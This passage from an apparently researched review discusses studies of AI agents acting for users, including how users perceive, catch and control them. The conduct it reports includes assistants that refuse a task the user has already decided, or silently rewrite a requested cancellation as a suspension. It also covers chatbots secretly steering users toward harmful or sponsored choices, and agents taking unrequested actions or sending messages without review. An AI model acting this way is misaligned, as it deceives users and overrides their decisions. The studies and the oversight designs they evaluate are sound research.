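| Problem | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the good option | Mentioned a hidden motive |
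|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the effect sizes that Sabour and colleagues report match the ones in the table.)

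The first column of percentages includes people who switched from one harmful option to another, so the neutral agent is the right comparison. Compared with the neutral agent, the manipulative agent increased harmful moves by 33 percentage points in financial problems and by nearly 30 in emotional ones. Most of the difference between the two kinds of problem also appeared with the neutral agent, which weakens Sabour and colleagues' argument that people are easier to sway about money. The list of tactics barely increased the number of harmful moves, so the hidden aim seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

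Few participants seem to have noticed they were being steered. At least three-quarters of every group called their agent helpful. The figures for hidden motives probably understate suspicion, because they come from open comments and nobody asked about motives directly. Even so, participants mentioned a motive about twice as often when the agent had tactics for financial problems, but that agent caused about as many harmful moves as the one without tactics.

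These participants were playing a role with a prewritten problem, and they had no money or friendship at stake. They also had little knowledge of their own to check the agent's advice against, which is close to what the "Decision-aid or Controller?" model assumes. A user who has known Maya for ten years should be harder to mislead about her.

Steering also works when people choose something they expect to receive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick an eBook to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22.3% of the people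 who talked to the chatbot promoting sponsored books reported any bias.

People may be better at spotting manipulation when they aren't absorbed in a task. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 participants recognised an average of about 7.5 of 11 manipulative patterns in chatbot responses, and 31 participants spotted favouritism towards a brand. They often missed patterns when they were concentrating on a task or when the pattern looked like ordinary help. Both conditions are likely when people answer messages through an agent.

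People can also sense steering that hardly works. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered an opening. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people who had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued the point openly.

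Yet the first group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale. These users had correctly sensed the attempt to persuade them, though it had barely changed their minds. Despite their doubts, they sent about as many messages as the control group.

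The small effect is less reassuring for social agents than it looks, because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. An agent that helps someone plan evenings out could favour a restaurant every time. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, though, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations.

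### When the approved text does something else

A social agent can also steer while carrying out a decision the user has already made. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that had formed a picture of their user over a long conversation and then received an instruction that didn't fit that picture.

Yang first had six models each spend ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove a senior employee, then asked them to write an email or announcement that went against the position they had reached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 texts, so the conversation must have caused most of the resistance. Of the 197 texts that the models wrote after a conversation, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies or softer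 wording. In another scenario, a founder decided against taking a company public and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote that the plan was only on hold or delayed.

Yang then tested how people respond, using 360 American participants and scripted assistant replies. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. Later in the story, they decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. Some assistants wrote it. Others objected first, or asked whether the participant wanted their opinion. The rest wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't mention the change.

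| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | "Tried to change my mind" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% | 2.57 |
| Objected, or offered an opinion (four versions) | 47–61% | 47–61% | 3.90–4.60 |
| Wrote a suspension instead | 86.7% | 11.7% | 2.37 |

Participants felt pressure from the assistants that objected openly, although every letter they sent with those assistants did what they had asked. The assistant that changed the letter seemed no pushier than the one that obeyed, but 45 of its 60 users sent the wrong letter. The open objections led fewer people to go through with the cancellation, but participants could see and overrule them.

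Yang argues that deciding whether to use an AI-written text doesn't by itself give someone control over the action the text performs. Suppose the user, who has turned Maya down twice, tells the agent to accept this time. Going by that record, the agent drafts "Friday sounds lovely, I'll confirm nearer the time." The user sees a friendly message, taps send and believes the dinner is settled, while Maya is still waiting for an answer. The user approved the message without checking it against the instruction, much as some of Zhang and colleagues' participants overlooked their own secrets.

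It is unclear how many of the 45 were misled. When Yang asked them after the letter had gone out, 34 said they wanted a suspension and only 11 still wanted to cancel. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and agreed with it, while others may have adjusted their answer to fit what they had sent. Even among participants whose assistant obeyed, 43% preferred a suspension by the end, which means many of them weren't strongly attached to cancelling an investment that didn't exist. The 11 clear mismatches are 18% of the group, which would still be a high rate for messages to friends. Participants couldn't edit the letter themselves, but they could ask for changes, and a request about its substance would have produced a correct letter.

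### What rejection and complaints miss

Users can reject an agent or complain about it for steering them only if they notice the steering, and in the book experiment some did not. The promoting chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral one, so it must have changed the choice of at least that share of its users. Even if this group included all of the 22.3% who reported bias, about 12% of users were steered without noticing. The true figure is probably higher, since some of those who noticed presumably resisted.

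Relying on complaints could even make agents worse. In Yang's experiment, the assistants that objected openly would probably have drawn the most complaints, and the one that rewrote the letter hardly any. A developer who used complaints to decide what to fix would remove the objections, which users can overrule, and keep the silent changes. Sellers also have a reason to prefer steering that users don't notice. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% reported bias. A company that loses customers whenever they notice promotion might accept the lower sales that come with hiding it.

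People sometimes react when they find out later that they were steered. Before learning about the sponsorship, roughly a third of participants had kept their book instead of taking a $1 bonus. Afterwards, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, or about one in seven of those who had kept theirs. In the search group, it fell by only 1.2 points, which could have been chance. These participants found out because the researchers told them. Formal complaints and appeals also depend on someone first discovering that there is something to complain about.

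### Whether disclosure would solve it

If hidden interests are the problem, the obvious remedy is to make agents disclose them. Experiments from 2026 partly support this, but their results differ on how much disclosure helps.

The least encouraging result comes from a shopping experiment. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". This reduced the share who chose a sponsored book only slightly, from 61.2% to 55.5%. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, the real effect could be anywhere from a 12-percentage-point fall to a 1-point rise. The researchers suspect that people saw the label but didn't connect it with how the chatbot described the books.

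Warnings worked better in politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their views. A short warning that such models can be "prompted" to persuade, and may present only one side, cut the change in views by about half. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference. People's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly. The warnings may have worked better here because people have political views to defend, whereas few care which of several promising novels they end up with. If so, warnings should give more protection to a user who already knows what to say to Maya than to one who is undecided.

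The largest reduction came from continuous disclosure. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the interface warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, marked manipulative replies and named the incentive behind them. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim on a 100-point scale without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Since no group got the warning alone, it's unclear how much the detailed labels contributed, but Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that a plain warning might have achieved much of the reduction.

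A bigger problem is that the interface took its information from the agent's own plan, which a company that wants to steer its users won't supply. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Better detectors might not be enough either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured changes in belief across 1,035 conversations and reports that the presence of manipulative strategies didn't correlate with how far beliefs moved.

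Some steering contains little that could be labelled. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate and balanced answer can still direct someone towards a commercially favoured next step. Advice to check reviews before buying may be sensible, or it may promote a particular review site. Similarly, "shall I book somewhere near Maya's office?" is a considerate question, but it may happen to limit the choice to partner restaurants.

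Warnings may also work less well for text that people send under their own name. In an experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a warning that AI could distort their writing, in some cases by making their political opinions seem more extreme. They still endorsed the AI's version as reflecting their views. Writing with AI is closer to a social agent's work than buying a book is.

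Suspicion also has a downside. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that short messages suggesting that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28% less effective at correcting people's beliefs. Similarly, a user who has learned to distrust the agent's suggestions might ignore a useful one, such as a reminder that Maya has had a hard month.

### Whether more options would solve it

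In the experiments where steering worked best, participants already had other options. Sabour and colleagues' participants could see the good option throughout and had rated it before the conversation. In the book experiment, each of the chatbot's searches returned five books, four of them unsponsored. The persuasion seems to have depended largely on how the chatbot described those four. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the alternatives flatly or with reservations. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control these descriptions, but it suggests that extra options do little good if the agent doing the steering also presents them.

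People can also be steered without going against their own opinions. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Similarly, a user might get three drafts for Maya, all polite refusals, and pick the one that sounds most like them without ever seeing a draft that accepts.

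Showing users their options may protect them better from a careless agent than from a disloyal one. *Morae* (2025) describes a web agent for blind and low-vision users that pauses when it finds several suitable options instead of silently picking one. In a small study, participants completed an average of 5.5 tasks with it and 3.9 with OpenAI's Operator, although the pauses took extra time. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested a display of the different routes an agent could have taken through a task. The display reduced overreliance on the agent's output and most participants preferred it, but it required more mental effort.

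Neither of those agents was trying to hide anything. If an agent were, the user would have to get the options from a source it doesn't control, such as Maya's original message or a restaurant list from another company. None of these experiments tested that, and users may see little point in having an agent if they must check a second source for every reply.

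## Surveys and interviews on what people want from an agent

Experiments show how people react to the few agents that researchers build. Surveys can cover many more tasks, but respondents mostly have to imagine the agent. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Sarah Wheeler and colleagues wrote 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen task per area, for 2,601 ratings in total. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

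| Area | Average | One of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Translating conversations |
| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards and quizzes |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Keeping track of medication |
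| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting stories or newsletters |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Writing a journal |

Most areas are rated close to 2 ("a moderate amount"). The exception is mental health, where respondents wanted the AI to do none of the task in 32% of ratings, compared with 10% for travel.

About 62% of respondents had a positive attitude towards AI, and more than half used a chatbot at least daily, so the general public would probably give lower ratings, though it might well rank the areas in a similar order.

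### Who wants more automation

The researchers used a regression to estimate how each factor relates to the wish for automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent mattered most, and each extra point on a five-point scale went with a wish for 0.47 points more automation. Respondents who trusted the agent completely therefore wanted about 1.9 points more than similar respondents who didn't trust it at all, which is twice the gap between travel and mental health. Even extreme worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with only about 0.3 points less. Having already used AI for the task went with 0.16 points more.

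These are associations from a single questionnaire. Trust may lead people to delegate, but people who like the idea of handing over a chore may also rate the agent as more trustworthy. The second-strongest predictor, wanting the AI to take the lead in a team, is nearly the same as the outcome it is supposed to predict.

Respondents rated how far each task affected their own well-being or identity, and how far it affected people they cared about. Surprisingly, neither rating predicted how much they wanted to delegate the task. If people keep some choices because those choices express who they are, as Scanlon's representational reason suggests, the identity rating should have helped predict this. But this is a weak test, because most of the 45 tasks, such as making flashcards, express nothing to anyone.

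Privacy concern didn't predict whether people wanted automation either, once the regression controlled for trust and the other factors. In Zhang and colleagues' messaging experiment, people worried much more when the agent had their secrets. These findings are compatible, since people can worry about an agent and still want it to do the work.

### Which messages people would hand over

Communication came second, and 25% of its ratings were for "the entire amount", the highest share in any area. This seems at first to conflict with Schaap and colleagues' experiment, in which the imagined daters cared more about having the final say than about accuracy.

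The conflict mostly disappears once one looks at the five communication tasks:

- drafting messages, emails or daily chat replies
- translating documents or conversations
- summarising meetings, calls or long text conversations
- scheduling appointments with providers
- dealing with customer service

None of the tasks involves deciding whether to see a friend, whom to date or what to promise a relative. When an agent books a dentist's appointment, the receptionist doesn't care who picked the time. Drafting a reply comes closest to a social agent's work, but the task description doesn't mention sending it, so respondents could easily have assumed that they would read the draft first. Each task received only about 58 ratings, too few for the researchers to compare tasks, and drafting a reply may have scored well below translation.

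The survey therefore shows that people will readily hand over routine communication, but not that they would let an agent answer Maya.

Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement also described, in their own words, how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this arrangement *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps oversight or the final decision.

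The study's own count gives this conclusion only modest support, since just 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned review, approval, choice or override. The true share of people who want these controls is probably higher, because the question was about how the AI should perform the task, and someone who takes approval for granted has no reason to mention it. Respondents who wanted no AI at all were not shown the question.

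The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on a survey of more than a thousand people around the world about AI in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. About eight in ten preferred an AI that asks before acting, even if that makes it slower. Among people who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error.

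This is probably the best available figure on approval, because the organisation is a non-profit with no agent to sell and the question mentioned a drawback. However, the organisation campaigns for more public say over AI, so it isn't neutral. The drawback was also mild, since waiting a little longer is easier to accept than answering forty requests a day. The published summary gives only one figure for all the settings, which may hide weaker feelings about family logistics than about money.

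### Two polls that both found 69%

Consumer polls about shopping agents show how much the wording of a question matters. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 69% of European consumers were uncomfortable with letting AI buy things for them. Three months earlier, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that 69% of Americans were open to it.

The first figure comes from Signicat, which sells digital identity services. The second comes from Croud (2026), a marketing agency that surveyed 2,000 people in the United States and 2,000 in Britain. Croud counted anyone who would let AI buy at least one thing without approving that transaction themselves. Its British press release, which gives a figure of 56%, includes the condition "in at least one category". That condition is missing from the headline of MediaPost's *Study* (2026), which gives 69% as the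 share of Americans open to AI purchasing on their behalf.

Other companies asked different questions again. Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to businesses, looked at product categories one by one. The payments company ACI Worldwide had YouGov question British adults, as SecurityBrief UK reports. The consulting firm Accenture produced two very different figures from one survey, which appear in Chain Store Age's *Accenture* and TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*

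| Sponsor | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signicat | European consumers (size not reported) | Uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them | 69% |
| Croud | 2,000 in the US | Would let AI buy something without approving the transaction | 69% |
| Gartner | 322 in the US | Would let AI make purchase decisions, in the most popular low-stakes category | 11% |
| ACI Worldwide | Over 2,000 in the UK | Trust AI to make everyday purchasing decisions | 19% |
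| Accenture | Over 25,000 in 16 countries | Would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase | 74% |
| Accenture | The same people | Would already let an agent complete a transaction | 9% |

Counting people who say yes "in at least one category" can turn a small figure into a large one. Suppose a poll covers ten categories, 11% of people say yes to each, and a person's answer in one category has nothing to do with their answer in another. The share who say yes at least once is then

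$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^{10} \approx 0.69.$$

So Gartner's 11% and Croud's 69% could in principle describe the same population. This can't explain the whole difference, because someone who lets AI buy soap will probably let it buy detergent too. But the two figures conflict much less than they seem to.

The sponsors' interests also differ. Signicat benefits if retailers worry about consent and identity, and its product chief told Gibson, "Customers want a copilot, not an autopilot." Croud benefits if brands prepare for AI shoppers, and its release suggests that consumers "may be far more ready for AI-powered commerce than brands realise". Each company asked a question that was likely to produce a useful headline, though that doesn't make either figure false.

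Comparisons within one poll are more reliable than the overall levels, because the wording stays the same. In Signicat's poll, 19% would trust AI with a small purchase and 8% with an expensive one. This suggests that people become more cautious as the price rises, whatever the true percentages are. Signicat also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them, and 39% chose keeping final approval while 32% chose being able to override the AI at any point. ACI's result for standing rules was less encouraging, as 69% said they didn't trust AI even when it follows rules they have set.

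These answers are useful evidence of what people expect, so a company that sends messages without asking can't plausibly claim that its users took this for granted. The answers are weaker evidence of how people will behave. In ACI's poll, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake, but they may change their minds once an agent has saved them time. None of these polls asked about friends, relatives or dates, so they apply to social agents only by analogy.

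### Threats to the user and to other people

In interviews, researchers can get closer to people's social lives and ask for their reasons. Wang and colleagues first asked 12 online graduate students how AI might support their social lives. They used these ideas and earlier research to draw 15 storyboards, on topics ranging from collecting a user's data to predicting how a friendship would turn out. They then discussed the storyboards with 18 students, six of whom were from the original 12.

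The students saw clear benefits in an assistant that could remember the names of a colleague's children, or point out a problem in a group without anyone seeming aggressive. They also worried about what AI would do to their identity. One expected to feel like an impostor, never sure whether he had done something himself or the algorithm had made him do it. Another thought that people who all follow AI suggestions would lose their quirks and become alike. A third wondered whether an AI that learned to behave like its user, only better, would make the user easy to replace. Several feared losing their social skills, and one said that someone who always asks AI how to handle confrontation would end up as "a human body for the AI to live through".

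Several students proposed a safeguard in which the AI offers options and the user approves one before anything happens. Three students doubted that this would be enough, because the AI would still choose which options to show. One of them imagined being stressed by a conflict and accepting a suggestion to step away, when it would have been better to work on the friendship. "Maybe I end up losing a friend," she said. She would have approved the suggestion herself, and no single message would have looked wrong.

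An agent that acts alone can also create work for its user. One student pointed out that if an agent posted ten times a day in his name, he would have to read all ten posts, since people would later ask him about them. The same applies to private messages. If the agent tells a friend that the user loved her new flat, the user needs to know that before they next meet.

AI assistance can harm other people in ways beyond awkward moments. Students said they couldn't tell whether an AI-assisted apology was sincere or just an efficient way to end a difficult conversation. Some would be less likely to answer a message if they found out AI had written it, because they see the time and thought behind a message as a sign of care. One didn't want to spend an evening with friends wondering "are they like having AI analyze me right now?", and having the user approve each message doesn't protect a friend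 from that.

The students also described a pressure to use these tools that no single user can escape. One said she would use them because most people were using them and she would otherwise miss out. Others imagined bots talking to bots while their owners grew no closer. If that is right, people could appear to adopt agents voluntarily even though many would have preferred that nobody had one.

Small studies are useful for finding reasons like these, but poor for estimating how common they are. If one person in ten has a particular worry, there is about an 85% chance ($1 - 0.9^{18}$) that at least one of 18 randomly chosen people has it. But the three students who doubted that approval would prevent steering are compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 4% to 41% in the wider population, assuming a random sample. These students had volunteered because they wanted more social contact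 online, nearly all had technical backgrounds, and some of the storyboards were deliberately provocative. Interviewees may also share a worry that they don't think of during the interview.

### Whether an agent takes no for an answer

Wang's students worried mostly about how an agent would affect their relationships with other people. But an agent can also message its own user unasked, and then it matters whether the user can make it stop. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined this in AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. They read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four ordinary assistants, to find out what determines when the software sends an unrequested message and what happens if the user rejects the message.

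The assistants generally contacted users only for a practical reason, such as a reminder, while companions could do so without one. One companion, Miru, sends a greeting after a long silence. A user can easily dismiss a useless reminder, but turning down a "thinking of you" message may feel like a personal rejection.

The projects also varied in how they keep the software quiet. In some, ordinary program code blocks a message under fixed conditions. The assistant Sentient, for example, holds notifications during quiet hours. In others, a language model decides, guided only by written instructions. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat goes further and makes sending the default. Its model must output a specific marker to stay silent, and anything else it writes goes straight to the user's phone.

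The projects differed most in what they do with a refusal:

| Project | What happens after the user says no | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next invitation to play a game comes later | A fixed delay |
| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions come less often | A model's judgement that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA (assistant) | The model shouldn't repeat the offer | The model following an instruction |
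| Miru (companion) | The response goes into a record of the relationship | How the model later reads that record |

These four refusals may look identical to the user. Feng, Xiao and Shen found no code in Miru that shows the user the record. They read the programs without running them and couldn't inspect closed commercial products, so the study shows which designs exist but not how often refusals fail. It does suggest that it is useful to ask whether code enforces a standing rule or a model merely reads it.

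The same problem would arise with other parties. If an agent proposes an evening to Maya and she replies "maybe later", a model like Leon's has to decide whether that was a refusal. If it gets this wrong, the agent may pester her in the user's name.

The researchers also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine described the AI as a romantic partner. The women knew exactly how the software worked but still felt that it made choices. One had programmed her companion to wake up on a schedule. She was moved when it looked up a school she had once regretted not attending, because in her view only the waking was programmed.

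Some of these women wanted less control than they could have had. The same woman went to considerable trouble to connect an email tool so that the companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. She left the messages unread out of respect for the companion. She doesn't mention the pen pals' interests in her account, although they would be corresponding with software that nobody was checking.

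Others set limits, often after something had gone wrong. One made her companion's file access read-only after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Another let her companion write what it liked, but had it delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. A third required confirmation before the companion spent money on takeaway food, but otherwise left it free. These are unusual users, and people who treat an agent as a tool may not want to respect its privacy. But their accounts suggest that people don't always know in advance which limits they want, and may discover them when something goes wrong.

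### Regret after a message has gone out

*Assistant or Actor?* looks at people using such an agent for the first time. Shiva Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five tasks and give ratings from 1 to 5 after each one. In the second task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student. The email went to a test account instead of to a professor.

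| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students described the missing confirmation as a problem, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. The researchers call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which users regret that the agent went beyond what they would have authorised, even though it did the job competently.

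The case is a little odd, because the task was to have the agent draft *and send* an email. One student acknowledged this ("Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written") but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review, in case the student wanted to add or remove something. The students had agreed to send an email but regretted being bound by its specific wording. Jack Luo's instruction to his agent left much more unspecified.

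The researchers conclude that regret came from the lack of authorisation and not from bad output, but their ratings don't clearly separate the two. The agent's success rating was 3.70 on the email and at least 4.30 on every other task, so some of the lost trust may reflect a mediocre email. The students answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which was likely to draw complaints about a missing safety step. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected their answers.

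In the assignment check, the agent only identified the right file and never submitted anything, so the students had no final action to approve. The comparison with that task is therefore also weak evidence for the researchers' claim that high stakes alone don't make people want approval. The study does give good support to a narrower finding, that people who are comfortable with AI object strongly when an agent sends something to another person without showing it to them first, even in an exercise with invented documents.

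All 20 participants were still willing to use the agent, although nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. On average, they agreed that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5), and 15 asked for better previews. People who regret a particular action seem to demand a specific control before they give up the agent.

### When helping to build the agent creates too much trust

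One way to build an agent that knows its users' wishes is to let them help describe those wishes. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain. The agents dealt with household energy, such as tariffs and the charging of electric cars, so the evidence concerns consumer decisions, not social ones. At the start, every participant wanted an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission, much like the chip traders who preferred the advisor to the delegate. Some could imagine giving it more independence once they had come to trust it.

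Each participant filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned the answers into a description of that person. In an hour-long interview, participants corrected the description and compared their own answers to three scenarios with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell revised the description and tried again. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered new scenarios.

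Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the agents did much worse on the new scenarios than these ratings suggested. Some agreed with their person every time, while at least one got the direction wrong almost every time. The agents did best on questions that most people answered the same way, where knowing the individual mattered least.

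The agents made systematic mistakes. They never chose "neither", although people sometimes did, and they picked "strong" support or opposition more often than people did. One participant, who was torn about a proposal, complained that the agent hadn't captured the "50/50 grey area". Whenever an agent and a person clearly disagreed about a plan to slow down car charging when renewable power is scarce, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The people were thinking about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents' reasoning focused on the electricity grid.

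A social agent with the same tendencies could do a lot of damage while remaining polite. It would give a definite answer for a user who half wants to see Maya and half wants a night alone, and if it favours whatever sounds cooperative, that answer would usually be yes. Each acceptance would seem reasonable by itself, so the user might take a long time to notice the bias.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants stopped testing once the agent gave good answers, so they finished with a run of successes. They had put work into the agent, which tends to make people value a thing more. They may also have taken fairly general statements as personal ones, as people do with horoscopes. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own. One participant had wanted cheaper energy for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly so that people wouldn't sit watching television.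 The agent pointed out how hard this could be for those households, and the participant then felt that it had captured "everything that I would want".

This last case is hard to judge, because the agent may have replaced the participant's view with a more respectable one or helped the participant find a view they would stand by. Another participant, who had opposed automatic control of appliances, realised after reading the agent's answer that they really objected to control by an outside company. Here the agent seems to have clarified the participant's own view. Fell acknowledges that people's views on unfamiliar subjects shift easily, so the participants' later answers aren't a fixed standard for judging the agents.

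Fell had no comparison group with ready-made agents, so the study can't establish that taking part caused the trust. The participants might have liked any agent that described them kindly. They were also mostly unfamiliar with energy policy, whereas people know their own friends and would catch some errors at once. Still, people can feel represented by an agent that doesn't represent them, which is a serious problem for using satisfaction as a test. A user could correct an agent's practice replies to imaginary invitations until they were pleased with them, and still not know how it would answer a friend's request that the practice never covered.

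## Tests of approval prompts, checkpoints and standing rules

Researchers can give people an agent that sometimes does things it shouldn't, then measure how many of those actions people stop, how long it takes them and how much in control they feel, instead of asking whether they are satisfied.

The most familiar control is to have the user approve every action, but even companies that sell agents doubt that this works well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, because people who see many requests start to approve them without looking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed alternatives that let users set an agent's permissions, compares them with five commercial agents, and finds sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and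 user control.

### One day under three systems

The most direct comparison is Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August 2026, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised a scripted assistant through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. Each of them used one of three systems:

- Participants allowed or denied every action.
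- A language model compared each action with the assigned task. It let 8 of the 18 actions through and left the other 10 to the participant.
- Participants set four standing rules before the day began, one for each kind of consequence. The options were "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never".

Yan classified the 18 actions by their consequences and by whether the assigned task required them. The task required 11, and Yan calls the other 7 *overreach*.

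| Consequence | Required by the task | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Book a $35 ride to the airport | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Sending or publishing | Send an RSVP to a dinner host; message a roommate; invite a colleague to a meeting | Call the airport about the flight; post publicly about the trip |
| Deleting | Bin a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old timesheet |
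| Reading private data | None | Read bank transactions; read private messages |
| None of these | Five actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar | None |

The five actions in the last row ran automatically for participants with standing rules. Yan set all the labels in advance, so a rule could not fail because software misread an action.

| Result | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
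|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who had set their own rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they stopped 20 percentage points less of it than people who had to approve every action. That difference remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the 14-point gap between standing rules and model review did not. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under all three systems.

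The rules also saved less time than you would expect from the number of requests, and the 13-second advantage over approving everything could easily be due to chance. Setting the rules took about half a minute, calculated by subtraction. Users only have to set them once, so rules would probably save more time over weeks than in a single day.

Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three systems, with no reliable differences. These ratings alone would not have shown any problem with the standing rules.

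### Why the rules stopped so little

Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Of the 140 rules that participants set, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 had run automatically.

If these participants had refused as often as the people asked to approve every action, their system would have stopped about 61% of overreach, slightly more than asking about every action did. One possible reason they said yes so often is that the most cautious people chose "never", so the assistant didn't ask them. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they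 had already dealt with the risks, but Yan's experiment can't identify the cause.

Recruitment is another possible problem, because Yan first assigned people to the systems at random but later added participants only to the group with standing rules. Among the participants assigned at random, the gap was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

Approving overreach isn't necessarily a mistake. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, including 88% of those who approved everything. A fairer test compares the outcomes with what participants wanted, which Yan had asked about for similar actions before the day began. Outcomes matched these earlier answers about 75% of the time for people who approved everything and 74% with model review. Standing rules didn't noticeably improve the match, which was an estimated 3 points lower than with model review, a difference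 that could be chance.

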